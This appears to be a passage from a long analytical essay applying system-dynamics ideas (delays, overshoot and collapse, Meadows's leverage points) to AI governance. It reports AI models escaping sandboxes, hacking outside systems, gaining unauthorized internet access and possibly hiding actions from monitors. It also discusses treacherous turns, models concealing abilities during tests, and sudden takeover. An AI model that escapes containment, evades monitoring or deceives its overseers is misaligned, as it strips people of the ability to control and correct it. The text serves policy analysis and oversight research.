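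By the same arithmetic, the longest delays matter most. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 18 per cent in the 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and sending its email, and by 60 per cent over the full 83 days. In the roughly 26 months between the AI Act's final adoption in May 2024 and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, capability would grow 13-fold at the slower doubling rate and 90-fold at the faster one.

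Those last figures apply only to safeguards designed for a particular level of capability, such as a fixed list of tests or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) built to hold a particular model. Much of the AI Act is more flexible. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of whatever they release, and that duty doesn't become outdated when models improve.

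The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up its own development, the gap widens. In the hyperbolic illustration by Li and colleagues, capability grows about 26-fold in the first year, whereas it would grow about sixfold if it kept its initial growth rate. Safeguards a year out of date would therefore lag about four times as far behind.

If C is METR's time horizon, a ratio of 8 means that models can complete tasks that take people eight times as long. The damage and the chance of a disaster need not also be eight times as great, because the harm an agent does also depends on which systems it can reach, what its operators let it do and how soon somebody stops it. The Medicare agent, for example, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so a public model of equal capability would have been less dangerous.

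Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between what AI can do and what people and institutions can prevent as G = C_AI − C_control, but stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may still have a margin, while a constant gap may already be unsafe. Similarly, a bridge can withstand three times its normal load if it was built for ten times that load, but not if it was built for only twice the normal load.

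The calculation shows that safeguards designed for a fixed level of capability become outdated in months, but judging the danger would require testing whether a particular safeguard stops a particular model.

Devoting more effort to safety might not close the gap either. Li and colleagues also model a race in which a fixed share of effort goes to oversight and the rest to capability. In the long run, whether oversight keeps up depends on how quickly returns diminish in each field, and the share makes no difference except in a borderline case. The model concerns the distant future, though, and a larger share for oversight could still gain valuable time before then.

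### Why people misjudge delays

Even decision-makers with good information often handle delays badly. Sterman (1989) showed this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* with the beer game, a board game developed at MIT. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill orders from the stage below and order more beer from the stage above, without talking to one another. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Beer usually arrives about four weeks after a player orders it.

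Customers bought four cases a week at first, then eight from the fifth week onwards. That was the only change in demand in 36 weeks, but it caused large swings in orders and stock. Players ran short, ordered more and more, and then had too much beer when the deliveries arrived. Orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 they would have been with a good ordering rule.

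Sterman fitted a decision rule to the players' orders to find the cause. A sensible player subtracts beer already on its way from the amount needed. On average, players gave this beer only about a third of the weight they gave the stock they had on hand. Afterwards, many blamed the customers because they thought demand had gone up and down.

In the AI case, the beer on its way corresponds to measures that governments or companies have adopted but that have not yet taken effect. People who forget these measures will keep adding more until they all take effect at once. The comparison is limited because legislators can read each other's laws, while the players could not see each other's orders. Sterman also analysed only 11 of the 48 games he collected, excluding those with bookkeeping errors or incomplete records.

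In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at MIT a graph of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub. In the easier version, the outflow was constant and the inflow switched between two levels, so the water rose and fell at steady rates. The average score was 77 per cent. When the inflow rose and fell gradually, the average was 48 per cent, although the only mathematics needed was adding up the difference between the flows.

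Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) found the same error with carbon dioxide. They told 212 MIT graduate students that emissions were about twice the amount nature removes, and asked them to sketch the emissions needed to stabilize the concentration in the atmosphere. Eighty-four per cent gave answers that broke the rules of accumulation. Many drew emissions levelling off above removals, but the concentration would then keep rising, just as a bath keeps filling while more water runs in than out. People who make this mistake underestimate how early they have to act, because they expect the stock to fall as soon as the inflow does.

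AI safety has stocks of this kind too. Suppose agents cause 12 security incidents a month and investigators can resolve 8. If better safeguards cut new incidents to 10, the monthly figures improve, but the backlog still grows by 2 a month. Vulnerable software also accumulates. During security tests in September, OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they had not released a new version, so the correction could not yet protect users.

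### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Waiting for evidence is risky when mistakes are hard to reverse, and Collingridge (1980) argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that they often are. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*.

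Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer options whose errors are easy to detect and correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this would favour models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can monitor or withdraw them, over models it publishes for anyone to download. But downloadable models let outsiders find errors the developer missed, so the aim of detecting errors can conflict with the aim of correcting them.

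The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science by nearly 100 experts, describes an *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh risks before they have much evidence. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared or make some harms impossible to prevent. Collingridge was concerned with the growing difficulty of changing a technology, whereas the evidence dilemma would exist even if changing course remained easy, because a serious harm might itself be the first conclusive evidence.

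To reduce the dilemma, the report suggests that developers or governments decide in advance which safeguards a given warning sign will trigger, or that developers be required to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Deciding in advance removes the delay of negotiating after a warning, but it does not make anyone notice the warning sooner. A rule that stopped training after any break-in would not have taken effect for up to 54 days after the Medicare breach. Requiring evidence before release would not have covered the breach, because it involved an internal agent that OpenAI had not released.

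### The training pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes respond much faster than legislatures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The report came 40 days after the Hugging Face hacking began and 29 days after OpenAI had traced the hacking to its own models. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

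OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dated it to 20 September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause therefore began on 20 September, either on the day of the incident or 18 days later.

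During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access during frontier training and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would let them hide their activity from its monitors. OpenAI resumed training three weeks before the public learned of it on 23 October.

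These pauses are good evidence against the claim that responses to AI always take years. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about a quarter during a 40-day delay, compared with eightfold during a 12-month delay. OpenAI could move quickly because it controlled every stage after attribution. It held the records, could make the decision and could stop the training itself.

Pausing quickly did not guarantee that OpenAI had solved the problem, however. Less than four weeks after it restarted its largest run, it had to stop training again because another model had got out. In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not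 verified this, so outsiders have only the company's word that some of the repairs work.

The company also chose when to stop and when to restart. Both pauses followed incidents serious or embarrassing enough to get its attention. A danger that harmed people slowly, or harmed only outsiders, might not have led to a pause.

### Hasty responses

A rapid response can also make matters worse. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities during the summer. Both decisions reduced the risk of another accident but interrupted the tests developers use to find out what their models can do. OpenAI's break-out exercise partly made up for the interruption.

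Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face stopped the July attack with the help of a Chinese *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run. A government that had banned such models for fear of AI hacking would have removed that tool. But attackers can use the same models, so this one case doesn't settle whether to restrict them.

Reporting rules can fail by producing too many reports. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If every company had to report every odd action by an agent within hours, agencies would receive far more messages like the one that Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice, and serious reports would be harder to find. The Australian review's question about thresholds is therefore as important as its question about deadlines.

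The AI Act's high-risk duties illustrate another problem with setting rules too early. Legislators set the original start date before the technical standards explaining the duties existed. The standards were late, so the EU had to postpone the duties after some companies had already prepared for the original date of August 2026.

Strong reactions to old information can also cause instability, as they did in the beer game. Control theory gives an exact result for a simple case. Let x be the difference between how strict the rules are and how strict they should be. Suppose a regulator learns of this difference after a delay D and corrects it at a rate k:

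dx/dt = −k · x(t − D).

If a regulator corrects a fraction k of the perceived error each month, using information that is D months old, the outcome depends on kD. When kD is less than 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks smoothly to zero. When it is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the rules swing between too strict and too lax before they settle. Above π/2, the swings grow. A regulator whose information is 12 months old can therefore correct at most about 3 per cent of the perceived error per month without overshooting, and correcting more than about 13 per cent a month would make the swings grow. If the information is one month old, the regulator can correct up to about 37 per cent a month without overshooting.

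If AI keeps advancing, a cautious regulator falls behind instead. When the required strictness rises steadily by v per month, the rules end up v/k behind it, so weaker corrections mean a larger lag. At the highest value of k that avoids swings, the lag is e · v · D, or about 2.7 times the amount by which the required strictness rises during the delay. Real regulators can reduce the lag by anticipating where the technology is going, though they may guess wrong. If they don't anticipate, only a shorter delay can reduce the lag without causing swings.

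## Overshoot and collapse as a model for AI catastrophe

A late response to fast growth leads to overshoot only if the growing quantity has a limit, and overshoot leads to collapse only if passing the limit does lasting damage. The argument that AI is heading for overshoot and collapse therefore rests on four premises:

1. AI capability, or the use people make of it, is growing fast.
2. There is a limit to how much of it people and institutions can safely oversee or absorb.
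3. Signals that the limit is near arrive late, and so do the responses.
4. Passing the limit damages the capacity to recover.

If the first three premises hold, overshoot happens unless someone deliberately prevents it. If the fourth also holds, collapse can follow. METR's time horizons support the first premise. The slow responses to the incidents of 2026 support the third, though OpenAI's training pauses show that some responses are quick. The second and fourth premises are harder to defend, because nobody has measured the limit or the damage.

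Overshoot would not be certain even if all four premises were true. Growth could stop before it reaches the limit, for example because money or electricity runs short. People could also anticipate the limit, like the bather who remembers the right tap setting.

### Who argues this way

The comparison with *The Limits to Growth* goes back at least to 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from harming humanity. He asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop an objection to MIRI's work: even if such AI arrives later this century, how can anyone know so far ahead what to do about it? The two looked for earlier attempts to foresee distant dangers and used the book as one of their test cases.

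The emails in Muehlhauser and Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) show that Sinick dismissed *The Limits to Growth* before he had read it. He thought that the modellers had overlooked how people replace scarce resources with others, and he doubted that four people of about 30 or younger could predict the future. He had the same doubt about MIRI, because its team was similarly young and inexperienced. Two weeks later he had read most of the book and was "very impressed" by how carefully it qualified its claims. It did discuss replacing scarce resources, and it argued that even unlimited resources would not prevent pollution from growing.

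Sinick's *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* (2013) appeared on the forum LessWrong on 21 July. Sinick pointed out that the modellers, like MIRI, were concerned with a threat that the world had never faced on such a scale and that could arrive with little notice. He also mentioned the book's point that people expect linear growth and are surprised by exponential growth. A reader commented that in both cases society was failing to take an exponential trend seriously. The comparison supports the first and third premises, but Sinick did not name a limit for AI or claim that passing one would erode anything.

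In *The collapse of complex societies*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick comes closer to the fourth premise. He asks whether AI brings new risks or is only the latest form of a risk that others predicted decades ago. He combines *The Limits to Growth* with a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that societies become more complex until further complexity takes more resources than it brings in. A growing share of their resources then goes into maintaining what they have, and they gradually lose the ability to cope with wars, pandemics and other shocks, until one of these brings them down.

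In Tainter's theory, resilience erodes because complexity takes resources to maintain, whether or not the society has passed a physical limit. Butterick does not explain how AI would add to that demand for resources. Tainter thought only a new source of energy could postpone collapse, and Butterick wonders, half-jokingly, whether AI might invent one.

*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) uses the model most explicitly, but for different limits. It warns that AI could follow an "overshoot and collapse" trajectory by using up good training data and damaging ecosystems. Its diagram of AI growth has six reinforcing loops, including competition, hype and investment, but only one balancing loop, the limited capacity to make models larger. Social and environmental harms do not slow growth in the diagram, because no one holds companies accountable for them. This goes further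 than the third premise, since a missing feedback loop is worse than a slow one. But Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker do not share MIRI's fears. They think warnings of extreme risk mainly feed the hype by presenting AI as powerful and inevitable.

Other writers state one or two of the premises without a model. In The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), the podcaster Nate Hagens reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that an economy could change faster than its institutions and culture can adapt. The Club of Rome's *All we need is futures resilience* (2023) describes both AI and climate change as existential risks and asks whether humanity can learn before it reaches a tipping point. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, from CASSE, a group that advocates a steady-state economy, links the race to replace human labour with AI to the pursuit of economic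 growth.

The newsletter The Closing Window claims that regulating a technology after it has done harm worked while innovation was linear but is "fatal" when innovation is exponential. That is too strong, because a quantity that doubles every 35 years also grows exponentially, but by only 10 per cent during a five-year delay.

### A worked run

The effect of each premise is easier to see with numbers. Suppose use of AI starts at 10 and doubles every period, and the limit is 100. Once people see that use has passed the limit, they halve it every period until it is no longer above the limit, and it then stays at that level. The numbers have no units and do not describe any real system.

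Use passes the limit in period 4, when it reaches 160. If people see this immediately, use peaks at 160. If they see it two periods late, use doubles twice more before they brake and peaks at 640. (For simplicity, people see the current level from then on.) In both cases use falls back to 80 and the limit is still 100. The delay makes the peak four times as high and the overshoot longer, but does no permanent damage.

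Now suppose that each period above the limit removes 20 per cent of it.

| Period | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, with delay and a fixed limit | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Use, with delay and erosion | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Limit, with delay and erosion | 100 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 26 | 21 |

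Without a delay, erosion does little damage. The limit drops once, to 80, and use settles there. With the delay, use is back down to 80 in period 9, but by then the limit has fallen to 33, so people have to keep cutting. Use gets below the limit only in period 11, when it is a quarter of what a fixed limit would have allowed.

The fall stops only if people can cut use faster than the limit erodes. If each period multiplies use by b and the limit by e, the ratio of use to limit is multiplied by b/e, so it shrinks only when b is smaller than e. At the peak, use is ten times the limit, and the limit falls by 20 per cent a period. Halving use every period would bring it down to the limit in five periods. If people could cut use by only 30 per cent a period, they would need 18 periods, and the limit would by then be about 1. If they could cut it by only 20 per cent, use would never reach the limit,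 because both would fall at the same rate.

The run assumes that the limit never recovers. If the limit grew back when use declined, use could rise again, leading to an oscillation or a slow return to the original level.

In World3, the limit sustains the quantity that is growing. People need food, so population falls when the farms fail. Human oversight does not sustain AI in this way, so AI systems could keep running and improving if people lost the ability to oversee them. In the run above, use falls only because people decide to brake. An AI overshoot could therefore leave AI capability high and still rising while something else, such as human control, collapsed.

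Training data fit the original overshoot model better. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on the output of earlier models got worse with each generation, which researchers call *model collapse*. If generated text crowds out human writing on the internet, using AI degrades the data needed to train it. But developers can keep archives of older human writing, so the supply would not fall to zero.

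### Looking for the limit

World3 measures farmland in hectares. Most people who worry about the limits of control over AI are thinking of vaguer things, such as human oversight, institutional capacity, and trust in information. For each, it matters whether anyone can measure it, whether AI use erodes it, and whether AI could also increase it.

**Human oversight** is partly measurable. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack would need about 49 hours. But overseers do not have to read everything, because they can check samples, have software flag suspicious actions, and keep agents away from important systems. How much AI activity people can safely oversee therefore depends on how much harm one missed action could do, which cannot be measured by counting actions.

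Oversight could weaken if people lost the skills it requires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses *enfeeblement* to mean a growing dependence on AI for mental work that people used to do themselves. An engineer who no longer writes code may become worse at finding faults in it. Companies could test for this by having engineers occasionally review code without AI.

AI can also raise this limit, because an AI monitor reads logs far faster than a person. But the monitor and the agent may share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when institutions depend on the same models, their failures may occur together. A second monitor built on the same model as the first might miss the same things, so doubling the number of monitors could give much less than double the protection.

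Some parts of institutional capacity are measurable, such as how long an agency takes to answer a warning or how many qualified inspectors it employs, but there is no measure of how much change a whole society can absorb. Feedback loops could erode this capacity. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes one in which governments expand AI surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

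Governments can use AI to process applications and reports faster. According to Butterick, however, Tainter thought technology could make organisations cheaper to run but not replace courts or armies.

**Trust in information** shows the clearest signs of erosion. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite Wordfreq, a project that tracked how often people use different words and shut down in 2024 because generative AI had "polluted the data". The pollution also ended a means of observing it. If the same happened to news reports or incident records, warnings would take longer to arrive. In the worked run, extending the delay from two periods to three doubles the peak to 1,280.

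Surveys can measure trust, but the results are ambiguous because people should trust pictures less when fakes are common. Technical fixes have had limited success. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an attack that can remove any invisible watermark from a generated image, and labels work only if the creator is honest. People can instead judge a picture by who published it, which would restore some trust even without a way to detect fakes, though AI can also imitate familiar senders.

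The argument still holds if the limit grows, as long as it grows more slowly than use. Muehlhauser told Sinick that a resource still runs out if need for it doubles every 20 years and supply doubles every 40. In the worked example, use doubles every period and reaches a fixed limit of 100 after 3.3 periods. If the limit doubles every two periods, use takes twice as long to reach it, and if the limit doubles every period, use never reaches it. AI that improves oversight therefore only postpones overshoot unless oversight grows at least as fast as the need for it.

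Developers could test whether oversight is keeping pace with models without defining a unit of oversight. They could plant examples of misbehaviour in agents' logs and record what share their monitors catch as models improve. If the share fell with each new generation, oversight would be falling behind. A steady share would be encouraging, provided the planted examples became as hard to spot as the misbehaviour the new models were capable of.

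### One event or many

Kasirzadeh (2024) offers the most developed case for the fourth premise in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover.

The *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes resources and eliminates the people who might switch it off, because both steps lead to more paperclips. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

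Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible, household devices are open to hackers, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Society survives each of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

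The shock that triggers a collapse need not be exceptional. Suppose a society can withstand shocks of up to 100 and loses 20 per cent of its resilience every period. After three periods its resilience is 51, so it can still withstand a shock of 50. One period later its resilience is 41, and the same shock makes it collapse. A society that has survived every shock so far may therefore be much closer to collapse than its record suggests.

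Resilience is a stock that harm drains and repair refills. A steady flow of harm is enough to exhaust it, even without exponential growth, if harm outpaces repair. The accumulative hypothesis therefore assumes less about the growth of AI than the overshoot argument does, but it needs more evidence about repair. Societies often respond to fraud, hacking or unemployment by strengthening their defences, so some harms could leave them more resilient than before.

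Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much accumulated harm would be too much. She suggests that others estimate this from historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. She answers the objection that so many interacting effects are impossible to track by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, because it shows what to monitor. Her answer explains why monitoring would be useful but not how anyone could do it. She also proposes testing the hypothesis with system dynamics simulations, but these would need figures for how quickly each harm weakens society. Without data, their results would depend heavily on the modeller's guesses.

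She also addresses the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is weak evidence for an unrecoverable collapse, since the disruption was global and societies recovered. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that considered an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in many places and in different circumstances, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why none of these people could survive and adapt. The accumulative route explains how a severe disaster might happen much better than it explains why the disaster would be permanent.

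Sienicki and Sienicki describe another permanent outcome that requires no disaster. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way of taking them back, and they might remain alive and prosperous throughout. Delegation by itself would not produce this outcome as long as people kept the right to revoke it, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions able to make the change. In terms of the overshoot argument, these safeguards are what would erode. Output might continue to rise, so ordinary economic statistics might not show this erosion.

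### Sudden takeover

The decisive hypothesis raises a serious objection to the whole analogy. In overshoot, harm usually increases as the system moves further past its limit, so people who notice it can still slow down. A sudden takeover might offer no such feedback. Grey and Segerie describe a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system appears to share human goals during training but reveals different ones once it is deployed and capable enough. Until then, its good behaviour would reassure people, and the first clear sign of danger might be the takeover itself.

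There might also be nothing to stop it. Kasirzadeh notes that in nature a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. By contrast, a superintelligent AI that acquired more computers would get better at acquiring them, and each gain would make it harder for people to intervene. In the worked run, this would amount to removing the brake as soon as use passed the limit. Shortening the delay after that point would make no difference.

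One reply is that overshoot does not require gradual harm. For example, a driver who fails to notice ice on the road skids suddenly. But a sudden takeover lacks the slow erosion that leads from overshoot to collapse in World3.

Delay could also explain why people missed the warnings. Even if a takeover were sudden, the abilities it required might develop over months or years and show up in tests or minor incidents. If capability doubles every four months, a response that takes 12 months must begin by the time capability reaches an eighth of the dangerous level. A response that takes 40 days, as OpenAI's first pause did, can begin at about 80 per cent of that level. So a company might still have time to stop when the danger was nearly obvious, but a government that waited that long would be too late.

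This reply is only partly convincing. It depends on people knowing roughly where the dangerous level is, and on the relevant abilities improving steadily enough to give a warning. A system that concealed its goals might also conceal its abilities during tests. If it did, people would have no signal to respond to, so responding faster would not help.

The two hypotheses also call for different precautions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralized controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict rules for developing the most advanced systems. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of specialized bodies that share what they observe, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread from one bank to another. She would use both approaches together. The network can correct some of its mistakes as harms appear, but controls against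 a sudden takeover would have to work before any takeover occurred.

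## Leverage points in AI governance

Strict controls, monitoring networks and new laws intervene in a system at different places, some of which give more effect for the same effort. Donella Meadows ranked these places in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*, which defines leverage points as places where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". Several writers have since applied her ranking to AI, usually concluding that companies and governments put most of their effort into weak measures.

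### Meadows's twelve points

The essay starts from an observation by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, that people who know a system well often sense where its leverage points are but push them in the wrong direction. *Stop Using Leverage Points*, a newsletter article critical of the idea, retells two of the essay's examples. Political leaders rightly see economic growth as a leverage point, but they always push for more of it, even where slower growth or none would help. In Forrester's model of a city, subsidized housing without new jobs for the tenants increased unemployment, which suggested that the city needed less of it.

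The Nautilus Institute's *Places to Intervene in a System* (2008) reproduces Meadows's list, which runs from the weakest point (12) to the strongest (1).

| Point | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 12. Numbers | Amounts such as taxes, subsidies and standards |
| 11. Buffers | The size of a stabilizing stock compared with its flows |
| 10. Physical structure | How material stocks and flows connect, as in a road network |
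| 9. Delays | The length of delays compared with how fast the system changes |
| 8. Balancing loops | Their strength compared with the change they have to correct |
| 7. Reinforcing loops | How strongly each round of growth feeds the next |
| 6. Information flows | Who finds out what |
| 5. Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints |
| 4. Self-organization | The power to add to the system's structure or change it |
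| 3. Goals | What the system works towards |
| 2. Paradigm | The shared beliefs that give rise to the goals, rules and structure |
| 1. Transcending paradigms | The ability to see that no paradigm is the whole truth, and to change it |

Changes near the bottom of the ranking leave the rest of the system as it was, while changes near the top alter what lies below them. Second Renaissance's *Donella Meadows & Systems Change* (2025) illustrates this with football. A team that replaces all its players may play better or worse, but the game is still football. Changing the rules or the aim of the game could turn it into another sport.

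Meadows called her ranking tentative and wrote that every item has exceptions that can move it up or down. *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* (Murphy, 2022) quotes her description of the list as "a work in progress" and an invitation to think more broadly. Meadows also warned that a system resists change most at its strongest leverage points. People who have built careers, companies and laws around a goal have reasons to defend it, whereas few will fight over a small tax adjustment.

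The placement of delays shows how uncertain Meadows's ranking of leverage points is. She wrote that she would have ranked delays higher if they were easier to change. She put growth rates above them because she thought slowing a system down was usually easier than speeding up the response to it.

In the formula for overshoot, however, halving the delay reduces the overshoot exactly as much as halving the growth rate, so their ranking as leverage points depends on which is easier to change. In AI, the ranking may be the reverse of what Meadows expected, since a legislature can set a deadline for reporting incidents more easily than it can halve the speed of an international race.

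### AI measures on the list

The table below places some AI measures, and some of the aims behind them, according to what each changes most directly.

| Measure or aim | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for training compute in the EU's AI Act | 12. Numbers | It determines which models have extra duties, not what the duties are |
| Fines | 12. Numbers | A higher fine makes a violation more expensive but leaves the rule unchanged |
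| Export controls on AI chips | 10. Physical structure | They change where computing hardware can go |
| Faster incident reporting | 9. Delays | Officials learn of the same incidents sooner |
| Illinois's annual audits | 8. Balancing loops | Auditors look for faults that somebody can then correct |
| OpenAI's training pauses | 7. Reinforcing loops | They interrupt the loop in which better models help to build still better ones |
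| California's auditor registry | 6. Information flows | It shows who the auditors are |
| Liability for harm done by AI | 5. Rules | It changes who pays for the harm |
| The European Commission's power to adjust the compute threshold | 4. Self-organization | The regulator can change part of the system without a new law |
| Company charters | 3. Goals | They state what a company is for |
| Economic growth or national advantage as a government's aim | 3. Goals | It determines which AI policies count as successes |
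| Seeing AI as a shared responsibility instead of a race | 2. Paradigm | It would change which goals seem reasonable |

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The exact threshold has little lasting effect while training runs keep growing. If a developer's largest run grows fourfold every year, doubling the threshold means the developer crosses it only six months later. Doubling the resources in World3 similarly added little time before collapse.

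Illinois's law provides for annual audits. An audit strengthens a balancing loop only if somebody acts on the findings, so the consequences of a bad audit matter as much as the inspection. If a fault appears at a random time, the next annual audit is six months away on average, and capability grows 2.8-fold in that time if it doubles every four months. More frequent audits would shorten delays (point 9) as well as strengthen the balancing loop.

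California's law provides for a registry of auditors. A registry helps companies and officials find an auditor and check who carried out an audit, but it doesn't correct anything by itself. If only registered auditors may conduct audits, the registry is also a rule (point 5), and whoever sets the conditions for registration has considerable influence over how strict audits are.

Liability changes incentives before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) mentions strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, and proportional liability as possible tools. But both depend on tracing the harm to a company. OpenAI could not have been held liable for the Hugging Face attack if nobody had traced it to OpenAI's models.

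The same paper summarizes a programme by the economist Daron Acemoglu that acts on several leverage points at once. He would equalize the taxes on labour and capital (numbers), so that companies gain no tax advantage by replacing workers. He would also direct public research money towards AI that helps people do their jobs, and try to change what the field regards as worthwhile (goals and paradigm).

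Charters are harder to place among Meadows's leverage points. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated its aim as ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. But Meadows judged a system's goal by its behaviour, not by what its members say. By that standard, a charter changes a company's goal only if it changes decisions, for example by leading the company to give up revenue. A charter that courts can enforce functions as one of the system's rules, whether or not anyone at the company believes in it.

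### Compute controls in several places at once

*Compute governance* means controlling AI through the hardware it needs. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes it as tracking and controlling where high-end chips come from and go, and uses it as a leading example of a policy that spans several layers of governance, from the technology itself to public policy. It also spans at least six of Meadows's points:

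- A limit on the size of training runs is a number (12).
- Restrictions on chip sales change the physical structure (10).
- Slower growth in the supply of chips weakens a reinforcing loop (7).
- A register of who owns large clusters of chips is an information flow (6).
- A requirement to obtain a licence for a large training run is a rule (5).
- The power to revise these measures as chips improve is self-organization (4).

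The AI Act's threshold also creates an information flow, because a developer whose model reaches it has to notify the Commission within two weeks. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ would be a change at point 12, but introducing it where no law existed before was a change of rules.

Meadows's scheme classifies specific changes better than whole policies. The same policy can be placed at almost any level depending on which part people notice, so calling compute governance "low" or "high" leverage means little until someone specifies which change a government would make.

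Published schemes disagree in this way about audits, for example. The blogger s1m0n, in *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, places them at the lowest level, as a buffer that catches problems before release. In Meadows's terms, they also belong among balancing loops. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) treats audits, continuous monitoring and openness about data as leverage points because they can bring large improvements "with minimal disruption". Meadows, by contrast, expected the strongest leverage points to meet the most resistance.

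### Does AI policy work too low on the list?

Nabavi and Browne (2022), in *Five Ps*, made the most detailed case that it does. They group the twelve points into four zones called parameter, process, pathway and purpose (the fifth P is the problem). They argue that most responsible AI efforts fall into the first two. Companies adjust algorithms, write software to measure fairness and publish guidelines, but seldom ask what the system is for.

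Nabavi and Browne's main example is a social media company whose platform spreads misinformation. The company can correct biases in its models (parameter), bring more varied people into its development teams (process) or set up an ethics board (pathway). But if it earns money by keeping users engaged, its models will continue to reward inflammatory posts, and it is unlikely to support changes that reduce its revenue. Changing the company's purpose would mean optimizing for something else. They mention Polis, a discussion platform designed to bring out points of consensus among people with different views.

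The example shows how a goal can limit what lower measures achieve. But Nabavi and Browne go too far when they claim that adjusting the algorithm would have no direct effect on the spread of misinformation. A company could limit how often users can forward a post, and false posts would spread less even if the business model stayed the same. Because its goal is engagement, the company might not want to set such a limit, or might later remove it, but the limit could still work while it was in place.

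From Intelligence to Wisdom, which s1m0n wrote with the help of AI, extends the argument to AI safety. It uses four levels: parameters (compute caps and technical safety work), feedback (monitoring and disclosure), design (laws and institutions) and intent (the aims of AI development). According to s1m0n, many AI safety measures act on parameters, where competing companies can get around them and developers have to update them constantly. The essay still describes such measures as fast, necessary and useful for gaining time.

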